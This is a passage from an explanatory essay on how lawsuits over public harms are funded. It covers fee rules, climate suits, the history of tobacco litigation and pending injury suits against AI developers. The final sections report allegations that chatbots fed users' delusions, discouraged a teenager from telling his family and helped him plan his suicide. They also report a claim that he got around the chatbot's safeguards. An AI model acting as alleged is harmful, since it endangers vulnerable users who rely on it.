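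The Court's reasons were plausible. A defendant that must pay fees whenever it improves its behaviour may decide not to. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *Buckhannon* that the catalyst theory could also reward a worthless suit if the defendant gave in only to avoid the expense or bad publicity. Fights over fees can also outlast the original dispute. *Is The 'Prevailing Party' Over For Civil Rights Attys?* (Karp, 2025) describes a Christian fraternity's case against the University of Florida that lasted less than two years and led to six more years of argument over $235,278 in fees.

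A late concession would help a company less than it helped Virginia. Lawyers told Karp that plaintiffs may now add a claim for token damages, because a damages claim keeps a case alive after the defendant changes its conduct. If the plaintiff wants only an injunction, the defendant must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not resume in order to end the case. A legislature can do this by repealing a law, but a company's promise is less convincing. In Clean Air Act suits, the court also still has to decide the penalties for past violations. Courts have also held that *Buckhannon* does not apply to the fee clauses in some environmental statutes.

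A defendant can also offer a good settlement on condition that the plaintiff gives up her claim to fees, which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed in *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986). The lawyer must then put her client's interest ahead of her own pay. Plaintiffs in California's state courts are better protected against a late concession, because *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* kept the catalyst theory.

### Asking a court to make the rule

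The groups that sued Exxon over Baytown had to show that its emissions exceeded a limit. A city that sues Exxon over climate change has no such limit to cite, so it has to persuade a court that the company committed a tort by producing and selling a legal product and allegedly misleading people about it. This kind of claim is much closer to what plaintiffs ask courts to accept when they sue AI developers.

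In 2004 eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five large power companies, including American Electric Power. They argued that the companies' greenhouse gas emissions were a public nuisance under federal common law, the rules that federal judges make themselves. They asked a federal judge to cap the emissions and lower the cap every year. Taxpayers paid for the governments' lawyers, and NRDC helped represent the land trusts, so its donors paid for part of the case.

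The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). It held that because Congress had given the EPA the power to regulate these emissions, judges could not do so under federal common law, even if the EPA had not yet set any limits. The Court left open whether the plaintiffs could sue under state tort law.

Other governments then tried state law. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor for the local costs of climate change. Their claims include nuisance, trespass and conspiracy. EarthRights International, a donor-funded nonprofit, has helped represent them. Many other local governments hired Sher Edling, a San Francisco law firm that works for a contingency fee and has also received several million dollars in foundation grants. The grants let the firm take cases that a contingency fee alone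 might not justify. If the firm wins, the donors get the precedent but no share of the fee.

The defendants have kept all of these cases from reaching a jury. Governments have been filing them for nine years, and none has reached trial, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026). Colorado's supreme court let Boulder's case proceed in 2025, and the US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. At the hearing on October 5, 2026, the companies argued that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act bar state tort claims over global emissions. The Trump administration supported them.

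*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several justices were sceptical of the constitutional argument. Chief Justice Roberts noted that people can often sue in their own state over harm that began elsewhere. But Justice Kavanaugh thought Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on pollution that crosses state lines. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case was about deception, not emissions.

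The Court had not ruled by early December. A clear win for the companies could end more than two dozen similar cases. The justices could also decide they took the case too early, because Colorado's courts have not reached a final judgment. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, so a four-four tie is possible. Either of those last two outcomes would let Boulder continue its case but would not settle the law for the other governments. The companies' lawyer admitted that the only harm they had suffered so far was the cost of defending themselves. Their opponents have also had to find lawyers for the eight years the case has gone on without a trial.

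A German case got further with a much smaller claim. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Huaraz, Peru, feared that a melting glacier would make a lake above the city overflow and flood his house. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, which has never operated in Peru. He asked for about €17,000, or 0.47 percent of the cost of flood defences, because a study had attributed 0.47 percent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to RWE. The environmental group Germanwatch supported him, and the German foundation Stiftung Zukunftsfähigkeit paid his legal costs from donations.

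A trial court dismissed the suit, but the higher regional court in Hamm agreed to hear evidence, and its judges and experts visited Huaraz in 2022. Lliuya lost in May 2025. The court's experts had put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 percent, which the judges considered too low to support his claim. But they said that German property law can require a large emitter to pay its share of the cost of preventing such harm, even if the threatened house is on another continent and many other companies contributed.

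RWE said, with some justification, that the attempt to create a precedent had failed. German courts do not generally have to follow one another's decisions, and a statement of principle in a case the claimant lost carries less weight than a judgment against the company. But Lliuya lost because of the facts about one house, so his defeat does little harm to the case of a claimant in greater danger. The losing side in a German lawsuit normally has to pay the winner's lawyers at rates tied to the amount in dispute. Lliuya asked for only €17,000, which kept that part of the bill small, and his backers could afford to lose.

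## How did lawsuits against tobacco companies get paid for?

Most of the lawyers who sued American cigarette makers before the 1990s worked for contingency fees and paid for each case themselves, so unlike Lliuya's backers, they could not afford to lose. Over four decades they sued on behalf of hundreds of sick smokers and bereaved families, none of whom ended up with any damages, according to *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021). In 1998 the biggest cigarette companies promised 46 states $206 billion. By then there was much more evidence against the companies, and the lawyers suing them had much more money.

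Legal scholars usually divide the lawsuits into three waves.

| Wave | Who paid for the plaintiffs' side | What the companies paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 to 1973 | Mostly lawyers working alone | Nothing |
| 1983 to 1992 | Lawyers working alone, and a few larger firms | Nothing |
| From 1994 | Dozens of wealthy firms, some of them working for states | About $246 billion promised to the states, and damages to some smokers |

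### Why the companies refused to settle

Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, filed the first suit in St. Louis in March 1954 and later dropped it. By then, lung cancer was killing more than 25,000 Americans a year, and studies attributed well over half of the deaths among men to cigarettes. Paying $10,000 per death for even half of those 25,000 deaths would have cost the companies $125 million a year and encouraged more people to sue.

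The cigarette makers decided never to pay any plaintiff. They faced thousands of potential plaintiffs, so they couldn't prevent a precedent by buying one off, as the developer does in the test-case example. R.J. Reynolds, one of the largest companies, explained in a confidential 1980 memo that if the industry lost or settled a single case, thousands of people might file claims, and even small payments to all of them would be "prohibitive". According to a 1977 memo, industry leaders wanted their lawyers to treat every case as "capable of establishing dangerous precedent" and to "refuse to settle any case for any amount".

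The cigarette makers never settled. To keep dangerous cases from reaching a judgment, they used litigation by exhaustion, which means making a case so expensive that the other side gives up. These cases were already costly because plaintiffs needed expert witnesses on cancer, statistics and advertising. The companies added to the cost by questioning plaintiffs' families, neighbours, former colleagues and childhood friends under oath. One woman dropped her suits after company lawyers spent days asking about her infertility and her adopted son's suicide.

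The companies also resisted giving evidence. When they had to hand over documents, they usually persuaded the judge to issue a protective order, which stopped the plaintiff's lawyers from showing the documents to anyone else. Like a precedent, evidence about what a company knew can help many plaintiffs once somebody has paid to find it, but the protective orders forced each lawyer to pay to find it again.

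By R.J. Reynolds's count, smokers and their families filed 127 cases between 1954 and June 1980, and only 8 went to trial. Otto Pritchard's suit, filed in 1954, went through two trials and two appeals before he gave up with a third trial approaching. In a 1988 memo about nine California cases that the plaintiffs had dropped, J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, paraphrased General Patton, saying that the company had won not by spending all its own money, "but by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his".

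The plaintiffs failed partly for lack of money, but also because jurors tended to think that smokers had chosen to take the risk, especially after 1966, when federal law put a warning on every pack. Company lawyers encouraged this view while denying that smoking caused cancer. Engstrom and Rabin think the plaintiffs lost mainly because of the costs they faced and the public's attitude to smokers. A plaintiff with more money might therefore have reached a jury and still lost.

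### Ten years of *Cipollone*

In 1983 three New Jersey law firms agreed to share the cost of suing tobacco companies, and they eventually filed eight cases. The best known was *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. Rose Cipollone, a longtime smoker with lung cancer, sued three cigarette companies, and her husband, Antonio, continued the case after she died in 1984.

The trial lasted from February to June 1988. The jury found that one of the companies, Liggett, had failed to warn smokers adequately before 1966 and had broken promises it made in its advertising. But the jury rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy, and it found Rose Cipollone 80 percent responsible for her own illness, so her estate received nothing. It awarded her husband $400,000 for his own losses, the first damages an American jury had ordered a cigarette maker to pay.

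Liggett never paid the award. In 1990 a federal appeals court cancelled it and ordered a new trial. The case then went to the US Supreme Court, which considered whether the federal laws on cigarette warnings prevented smokers from suing under state tort law. In June 1992 it ruled that the 1965 law did not, but that a 1969 law blocked most claims that a company's advertising should have carried stronger warnings. Smokers could still sue over broken promises, deliberate fraud and conspiracy.

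The plaintiff's side had paid for a ruling that every American court had to follow, and part of it was useful to smokers who sued later. Five months after the ruling, with a new trial months away, the Cipollones' son agreed to drop the case. Marc Edell, the family's lawyer, said the case "had become a financial drag". A lawyer for Philip Morris, another of the defendants, said the outcome showed how difficult and expensive such cases were to try.

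The plaintiffs' law firms disclosed their costs when they asked to withdraw from two of their other cases. The federal judge's decision in *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc* (Lechner, 1993) recorded that preparing and trying *Cipollone* had cost more than $500,000 in expenses and about $2 million in lawyers' and paralegals' time. Disputes after the trial added about $150,000 in expenses and $900,000 in time, bringing the total to at least $3.5 million, or very roughly $9 million in today's money. Across the eight cases, tobacco company lawyers spent 292 days questioning witnesses before trial, and the plaintiffs' lawyers spent 107. The plaintiffs' lawyers also had to prepare for the companies' days of questioning.

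They could not have earned this back from one smoker. The state court opinion that decided the other request, *Smith v. RJ Reynolds Tobacco Co* (Stern, 1993), quotes the fee contract of Doris Smith, another client. The firms would first recover their expenses from any award, then take a third of the next $250,000, a quarter of the $250,000 after that, and a fifth of the following $500,000. On those terms, the expenses in *Cipollone* would have used up the whole $400,000, leaving nothing for the lawyers' time or for the family. Even if $1 million had been left after expenses, the firms would have received only about $246,000 for their time.

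Smith's family thought the law firms had understood this from the start and were gambling that one victory would make the tobacco companies settle the other cases. The law firm in the test-case example makes a similar bet on later clients, but if the defendant never settles, each of those clients also needs an expensive trial.

### When can the lawyers give up?

New Jersey's rules let a lawyer ask to leave a case that has become an "unreasonable financial burden". The firms handling the *Haines* and *Smith* cases could not find replacements, even though they offered to give up any claim to the money they had already spent.

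Judge Lechner refused to let the firm in *Haines* withdraw. He reasoned that a lawyer who takes a case for a contingency fee knows it might lose money, and gets a larger share of any win in return. If firms could leave whenever a case turned out badly, he argued, contingency fees would no longer give people of modest means access to the courts. He also said that if Jordan's memo accurately described how the companies behaved, the attitude in it was "intolerable".

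Charles Wolfram, an expert on legal ethics, supported the firms, arguing that refusing to let them withdraw would do more harm than allowing it. He said lawyers would be less willing to try new kinds of claim if they could never withdraw, and defendants would have even more reason to run up costs. The judges in *Smith* found this persuasive and set a looser test. A firm can withdraw if the likely award, multiplied by the chance of winning it, is substantially less than the cost of finishing the case. For example, if *Smith* had a 40 percent chance of winning $400,000, its expected value would be $160,000, so a remaining cost of $2 million would be a good reason to withdraw. The judges sent the case back because the firms had not produced estimates for *Smith* itself.

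Both rules have a weakness. Lechner's rule protects a client who already has a lawyer but may make it harder for the next client to find one. Under the *Smith* test, a defendant that makes a case more expensive also makes it easier for the plaintiff's lawyers to leave. Neither rule would have mattered much to a group with donors, such as the NAACP.

### Sixty law firms share the bill

In March 1994 about 60 leading plaintiffs' firms filed *Castano v. American Tobacco* in a federal court in Louisiana. Each firm put in $100,000, for an initial total of about $6 million. That was almost as much as the New Jersey firms had spent on eight cases in a decade, including the value of their time. Many of the 60 firms had made fortunes suing asbestos manufacturers. Rustad (2001), in *Smoke Signals from Private Attorneys General in Mega Social Policy Cases*, credits that money with making the new tobacco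 cases possible.

Rival firms paid for the case together and expected to share the fee, which reduced the free-rider problem among lawyers. If the case failed, each firm would lose little more than its contribution and its lawyers' time, so the tobacco companies could not exhaust the group as easily as they had lawyers working alone.

The firms also changed their legal claim, seeking a class action for about 90 million people on the grounds that tobacco companies had hidden nicotine's addictiveness and adjusted its level to keep customers smoking. They asked the companies to pay for quitting programmes, medical check-ups and addiction research. Because they didn't seek damages for cancer, they didn't have to prove that cigarettes had caused each smoker's disease.

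A trial judge approved the class in 1995, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision a year later. It held that the states' laws differed too much for one trial to deal with everyone's claims. The group responded by filing 25 class actions in individual states, according to a court opinion published by Leagle, but most of them failed.

Arbitrators eventually awarded the group about $1.3 billion anyway for its part in the California settlement. Some of its lawyers had sued there under a state law that let private plaintiffs act for the public. Overlawyered, a blog critical of plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that the group had never represented California. A New York judge struck down the award as irrational, but an appeals court restored it.

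### Mississippi sues for its own money

In May 1994, two months after the *Castano* suit, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the cigarette companies to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers. According to Our Tupelo, the idea came from Mike Lewis, a lawyer who had just visited a friend with cancer. Moore also brought in Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who had grown rich from asbestos cases.

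Mississippi paid for much of the smokers' treatment through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Moore argued that the companies had enriched themselves unjustly by selling cigarettes and leaving the state with the medical bills. This argument avoided the defence that had worked best with juries, that smokers had chosen to smoke, because the state had made no such choice. Moore also filed in a chancery court, where a judge normally decides the case without a jury.

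The states' legal argument was weak in places. They had lost money only because smokers were ill, so they were seeking compensation that smokers themselves had usually failed to win. The economist Kip Viscusi argued that states gained financially from smoking, because smokers paid cigarette taxes and often died before they could collect pensions or need years of nursing care. If a court had accepted that calculation, it might have awarded the states little or nothing.

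The lawyers took Mississippi's case because so much money was at stake. The state eventually settled for $3.4 billion. If the lawyers had expected a one-in-ten chance of winning that much and a fee of 25 percent, the case would have been worth $85 million to them on average. A national class action would have been worth even more, but a judge had to approve the class first, whereas a state could sue for its entire medical bill without needing permission to represent the smokers.

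Private law firms paid the costs of the states' suits and would have borne the loss if the suits had failed, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*. Taxpayers therefore risked little. The Congressional Research Service's *Attorneys' Fees in the State Tobacco Litigation Cases* reports that most of the states that hired outside lawyers agreed to some form of contingency fee, and that in a few the percentage depended on how long the case lasted. Minnesota, Florida, West Virginia and Massachusetts soon followed Mississippi in suing, and most of the other states had sued by the summer of 1997.

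### The documents

The lawsuits of 1994 also started with evidence that earlier plaintiffs had lacked. Merrell Williams, a paralegal in Kentucky, had copied confidential papers belonging to the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. He and other whistleblowers made internal documents public from 1993. The documents showed that companies had manipulated nicotine levels, suppressed evidence about health and aimed advertising at teenagers. The companies said that Williams had stolen the papers. Ron Motley, a lawyer on the other side, said "he liberated them", according to the reporter Mark Curriden.

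Lawyers got free evidence from the leaks and learned what else to ask for. When judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss the states' cases in 1995, the companies had to hand over much more in discovery. Jurors could still blame a smoker for taking a known risk, but that was harder after reading how the companies had misled her about it.

The companies' refusal to settle worked only if all of them kept to it. Liggett, with only about 2 percent of the market, settled in 1996. In a broader deal in 1997, it promised the states a quarter of its pretax income for 25 years. It also agreed to state on its packs that smoking is addictive and to hand over more documents, including notes from meetings with the other companies' lawyers. By then the industry's legal bills exceeded $600 million a year, and it had begun to face the same kind of pressure it had put on its opponents.

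### What the companies agreed to

The companies first tried to end the litigation with a single national deal, which would have cost them $368.5 billion. They would have accepted federal regulation of nicotine in return for protection from future class actions. Congress never passed the legislation the deal required. Between July 1997 and May 1998, the companies settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, the four states closest to a verdict, for about $40 billion over 25 years. The Minnesota settlement came during closing arguments.

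The other 46 states, along with Washington, D.C. and five US territories, signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. Its main terms were as follows:

- The four largest companies would pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years.
- They could no longer advertise on billboards or aim advertisements at children, and they had to limit their sponsorship of events under brand names.
- They would close the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied for them, and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had paid for misleading science.
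- They would provide about $1.5 billion for a foundation to run campaigns against smoking.
- They would put the documents from the lawsuits on public websites.
- The states would give up their present and future claims against the companies.

The companies also agreed to pay the states' outside lawyers. In December 1998 arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion to the lawyers for Mississippi, Florida and Texas. Scruggs had earlier guessed that the total for all the states might reach $18 billion and look "a little obscene", according to the Cato Institute, which opposed the lawsuits. The lawyers had risked their own money on a legal theory that no appeals court had approved, so they deserved a high return. But most states sued only after others had shown that the cases could survive a motion to dismiss, so their lawyers took much less risk than Mississippi's.

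### Smokers paid most of the bill

The tobacco companies covered most of the settlement by raising prices rather than out of their profits. They promised all 50 states a total of $246 billion over 25 years, or about $9.8 billion a year. Americans were buying roughly 23 billion packs of cigarettes a year in 1998, so the payments averaged about 43 cents a pack. The largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack around the time they signed the agreement.

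The agreement linked each year's payment to the number of cigarettes sold. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer pointed out in 1998, while the national deal was still under discussion, that payments like this work much like a cigarette tax. They give a company no reason to make a safer cigarette, because the company owes the same amount per pack however dangerous the cigarette is. They also fall on current smokers, many of whom the companies had misled.

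Like a tax, though, the settlement discouraged smoking. Cigarette sales typically fall by about 4 percent when the price rises by 10 percent. A pack cost a little over $2 in 1998, so a 45-cent increase would have cut sales by about 8 percent. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003. Among adults, it fell from about 24 percent in 1998 to 14 percent two decades later and has fallen further since.

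The lawsuits did not cause all of this. States also raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking indoors during those years, and attitudes to smoking changed, so Diana (2022), in *Tobacco industry settlement*, considers the settlement's effect uncertain. In *Tobacco Control Strategies*, Rabin rated litigation as somewhat less successful than public information, clean-air rules and taxes. That comparison understates the lawsuits' contribution if it leaves out the higher cigarette prices they caused. The lawsuits also drew attention to the industry's behaviour, and Engstrom and Rabin argue that this made it easier for politicians to act against a powerful industry.

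Many supporters of the settlement had expected the states to spend the money on helping people quit, but the agreement did not require it. From 2000 to 2019, the states spent only 2.6 percent of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking. North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers, and in New York $700,000 paid for sprinklers at a public golf course. Mississippi had planned to save its share for health care, but in 2005 its legislators began using it to cover Medicaid deficits, according to Insurance Journal (2015). The states' best defence is that they had paid smokers' medical bills with money that could have gone to roads or schools, so they could reasonably spend the repayment on those.

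The payments also gave the states a stake in the companies' sales. A smaller manufacturer that had not signed the agreement could sell cheaper cigarettes, and the states could lose money if it took customers from the companies that had. The agreement has about 18 pages of rules on this problem (Idaho Attorney General, 2018). The states also passed laws that make manufacturers that did not sign set aside similar sums, which protects the settling companies from cheap competition.

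### What later plaintiffs could use

Later plaintiffs benefited most from the tobacco companies' documents. The companies had to help lift the protective orders that had kept these records secret, and the public archive now holds nearly 15 million documents. Lawyers anywhere can search it without paying for years of discovery.

Attorneys general who sue other industries, as several are now suing AI developers, can cite the tobacco settlement as a success, but it set no legal precedent. The Iowa Supreme Court had already upheld the dismissal of that state's common-law claims for smokers' medical costs in 1998, ruling that the state's losses were too indirect. After the settlement, the other states no longer had a reason to seek a more favorable ruling from their own appeals courts. In 1999 federal appeals courts began rejecting similar claims by union health funds, largely for the same reason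 as the Iowa court.

The rulings that bound other courts mostly came from cases that the plaintiffs lost or dropped. *Cipollone* decided which claims federal law allowed, and *Castano* made national class actions harder to bring. The federal government also sued the companies in 1999, at taxpayers' expense. After a nine-month trial, a judge found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. But an appeals court had already ruled that the government could not make them give up past profits under the racketeering law it was using.

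*Engle v. Liggett*, a class action for smokers in Florida, produced the most useful ruling. In 2000 a jury ordered the companies to pay $144.8 billion in punitive damages. Florida's supreme court cancelled the award in 2006 and required the smokers to sue individually. But it let them rely on several of the jury's findings, including that smoking causes certain diseases and that the companies had concealed its dangers. Smokers in the class therefore don't have to pay experts to prove those points again.

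Thousands of people sued on this basis. By October 2018 the companies had paid more than $800 million in judgments, and about 2,300 cases were still pending. In 2015 three companies also agreed to pay $100 million to settle the *Engle* suits in federal court (Medical Xpress, 2015), abandoning their refusal to settle with smokers. Cheaper proof did not guarantee that smokers would win. Of the 258 *Engle* suits tried by July 2019, smokers won 102, companies won 102, and 54 ended in mistrials.

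Smokers outside Florida can use the documents but not the jury's findings. By January 2007 the companies had paid judgments in only six individual smoking cases. Between 1999 and 2019, 68 tobacco suits against Philip Morris outside the *Engle* group reached a verdict, and the company won 44 of them.

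## Who pays for the private lawsuits against AI developers?

Most lawyers who sue AI developers for private clients work on contingency, and some worked on earlier mass litigation. Hagens Berman, which has a federal suit against OpenAI, represented 13 states against the tobacco companies. Matthew Bergman spent about 25 years suing over asbestos before he founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in Seattle in 2021. Despite its name, the Center is a law firm that takes a share of what its clients recover.

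### Firms, nonprofits and investors

Nonprofits funded by donations share many of these cases with law firms. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a nonprofit run by the lawyer Meetali Jain, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one with Bergman's firm and two with McKool Smith, a commercial trial firm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts a dozen earlier complaints that the group and its partners had filed against OpenAI in California's courts.

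The partners have different aims. Bergman's firm wants technology companies to make consumer safety central to their economic decisions, and a large settlement can achieve that as well as a judgment can. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, hopes the suits it helped launch against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google will set precedents for how the law treats AI, according to its *Policy in Action*. Neither nonprofit names donors or gives a sum when it describes the cases, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cost donations cover.

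A third possible source of money is the litigation funder, an investor who pays for a case in return for a share of the award. There is no public evidence that litigation funders are backing the chatbot injury suits, but most American courts don't make plaintiffs disclose who is funding them.

A plaintiff whose lawyers work on contingency, for a share of any award, may still have to pay the lawsuit's other expenses. One would-be plaintiff, who alleged that the leader of a frontier laboratory had committed a crime, found a law firm willing to work on contingency. Win or lose, the plaintiff still had to pay for depositions (interviews under oath before trial), expert witnesses and possibly bodyguards. A supporter publicly asked people worried about AI safety to donate, and the plaintiff promised them a tenth of any winnings. The appeal named neither side, so outsiders can't easily tell whether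 the money arrived or which lawsuit, if any, followed. Large injury firms normally advance such expenses, but this firm was apparently unwilling to, though the appeal gave only the plaintiff's side.

### What *Garcia* left behind

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself in Florida after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law represented her.

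In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had inflicted emotional distress on purpose. The judge let most of her other claims proceed, including product liability, negligence and wrongful death. She also allowed the argument that Google was liable as a component supplier.

Tech Justice Law summarised the order as holding that the company's language model is a product and that its output is not protected speech. That goes further than the judge, who limited the first point to claims about the app's design and left the second undecided. Winning lawyers often describe a favourable order too broadly, but a judge in another state will go by the text of the order.

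In January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the order, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms.

Garcia's case left one trial judge's order and no binding precedent. Her lawyers included a nonprofit that wanted a precedent, but the case still ended in a settlement, as one would expect when the client decides whether to settle. The case may also have helped change the product. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before it settled.

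Her lawyers also kept the experience they gained from her case. Tech Justice Law's first suit against OpenAI drew heavily on the claims and findings of the Character.AI case, they explained in a court filing granted by the Superior Court of California's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026). They had also already hired experts whose work would probably be useful against OpenAI. A firm with many similar cases can therefore recover part of what it spent on the first one, which makes it a repeat player on the plaintiffs' side. Rival firms can copy the legal arguments from the public file, but they don't gain the experience of working on the case.

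### From one family to 33 cases

That first suit against OpenAI was *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in August 2025. Their lawyers were Tech Justice Law and Edelson PC (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Tech Justice Law later left the case. Jay Edelson's firm also represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Fortune (2025) called the estate's suit the first to link a chatbot to a homicide. The estate wants damages and an order that OpenAI install safeguards.

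In November 2025 Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits, one of them with the Lanier Law Firm, a Texas trial firm. They then asked the California courts to put these and *Raine* before one judge. All eight concerned GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Five were about deaths, and two of the dead were minors. In four of the eight, the lawyers also claimed that OpenAI had broken California's law against deliberately helping someone commit suicide. If a court accepts that claim, the plaintiffs can use the violation as evidence of negligence and will have less need to prove what a reasonable AI company would have done.

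OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and the Adams estate, both Edelson's clients, opposed it, which is understandable because joining a group delays a plaintiff who is ahead of the others. The judge granted the request in February 2026, when it had grown to cover 12 cases, and paused all of them until the courts assigned a judge to run the group.

Plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply* (Swift, 2026). There were 33 by December 1. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes one of the newest plaintiffs, Charbel Habib of Rabieh, Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April. As of early December, Judge Schulman does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product or set a date for a first trial.

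Other private suits remain outside the group, including two over the family killings in Connecticut. Edelson's case in state court concerns the mother's death, and Hagens Berman's in federal court concerns the son's suicide. Judge Seeborg refused to wait for the state court because he had "substantial doubt" that its proceedings would settle everything in the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both firms may therefore have to pay for much of the same evidence about the chatbot conversations.

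The most useful early order for a private plaintiff came in another San Francisco case, in which a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. Within about a week, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order may have protected her, but it did not settle who pays when a chatbot causes harm.

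### How one judge makes the cases cheaper

Unlike in a class action, each family in a coordinated proceeding keeps its own lawyer and its own claim for damages, but one judge manages the evidence and decides the legal questions that the cases share. The lawyers who requested coordination estimated that the first eight cases would need depositions of at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If lawyers in each of the eight cases questioned the same 20 employees separately, they would take 160 depositions.

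Suppose that $3 million of the $4 million bill in the test-case example goes on work that would be the same in every case, such as studying how the company tested its model. A family has a death claim worth $10 million and a 40 percent chance of winning it. A contingency-fee firm that takes one-third would earn $1.33 million on average, so no such firm would spend $4 million on the case. If 33 cases split the common work, each case's share is about $91,000. The total cost per case drops to about $1.09 million, and the firm can expect a profit.

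A firm that signs its first client after the shared work is finished could still use it without paying. To prevent this, judges in large coordinated cases often order lawyers to put a percentage of each recovery into a fund for whoever did the work. This resembles the royalty on precedents that Landes and Posner thought would be hard to collect. Judges can collect the percentage because they control the cases and can see who recovers money, but they can't charge a lawyer in another state who merely cites the ruling.

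Plaintiffs who share work also share the risk that it fails. California judges can exclude expert testimony that rests on weak reasoning, and the lawyers who asked for coordination expected both sides to challenge each other's experts. If Judge Schulman excluded the plaintiffs' main expert on how chatbots affect mental illness, that one ruling could damage most of the 33 cases.

Coordinating the cases could help or hinder precedent. A single appeal could decide the product question for every case in the group and for the rest of California. But coordination also makes it easier for OpenAI to settle with everyone at once, which would make an appeal unnecessary. The plaintiffs' lawyers were trying to get these questions before an appeals court, but they were also planning for such a deal. They told the court that settlements in mass litigation almost always depend on somebody first bringing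 the cases together.

### Arbitration and secrecy

In late 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers sent most disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that creates no precedent, and barred class actions. New users could opt out within 30 days, though presumably few did. The standard consumer terms of Anthropic and Google at that time instead sent American users' disputes to courts in California.

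Such a clause affects some victims much more than others. A wrongful-death claim belongs to the relatives, who usually never agreed to the terms, and California courts generally don't hold them to the dead person's agreement. A minor can usually cancel a contract. People attacked by a user have no contract with the developer. The clause is most harmful to an adult who used the chatbot, became ill and survived, as several of the plaintiffs in San Francisco did.

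Arbitration clauses can delay even lawsuits brought by children's families. A Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration based on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Families with a lawyer willing to fight such a clause may well defeat it, but the fight makes the case more expensive before a court considers the harm.

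Courts don't always enforce these clauses. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, but then dismissed their antitrust claim. The ruling gives the families only modest encouragement, because it came in a competition case against Microsoft rather than an injury case against OpenAI.

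Secrecy raises the cost for later plaintiffs even when a case stays in court. The lawyers in the OpenAI group expect detailed protective orders, like the ones that kept tobacco documents from other plaintiffs for decades. Firms in the group can share what they find, but a lawyer outside it, with a case in Florida, may have to request the same documents herself. And because Character.AI's settlements are confidential, she can't tell a client how much similar claims settled for.

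### Did the chatbot cause it?

*Garcia* settled before anyone had to prove that a chatbot caused a death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims to depend on whether the chatbot caused the harm and on the facts of each case, so coordination can only partly reduce the cost of litigating causation.

OpenAI's reply to the Raines shows the problem. In November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam had been thinking about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had got around its safeguards. The Raines say that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family and helped him plan his death. All of these claims could be true, and a jury would still have to decide whether Adam would have lived if OpenAI had designed the product differently.

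Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death, with exceptions that vary by state. A plaintiff can overcome this rule more easily if the defendant could foresee the suicide, and OpenAI's long records of what users told the chatbot can help show that it could. The same records can help the defence, because people also tell chatbots about other troubles that might have led to the suicide.

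The inquiry into other causes hurts families. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended their son's memorial service. A defendant in a wrongful-death case can legitimately look for witnesses who knew the boy. But tobacco companies used similar questions to wear plaintiffs down, and a family that expects them may decide not to sue. Lawyers will prefer cases with few competing explanations. The Habibs' lawyers stress that their son had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

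### Defences that could end a case early

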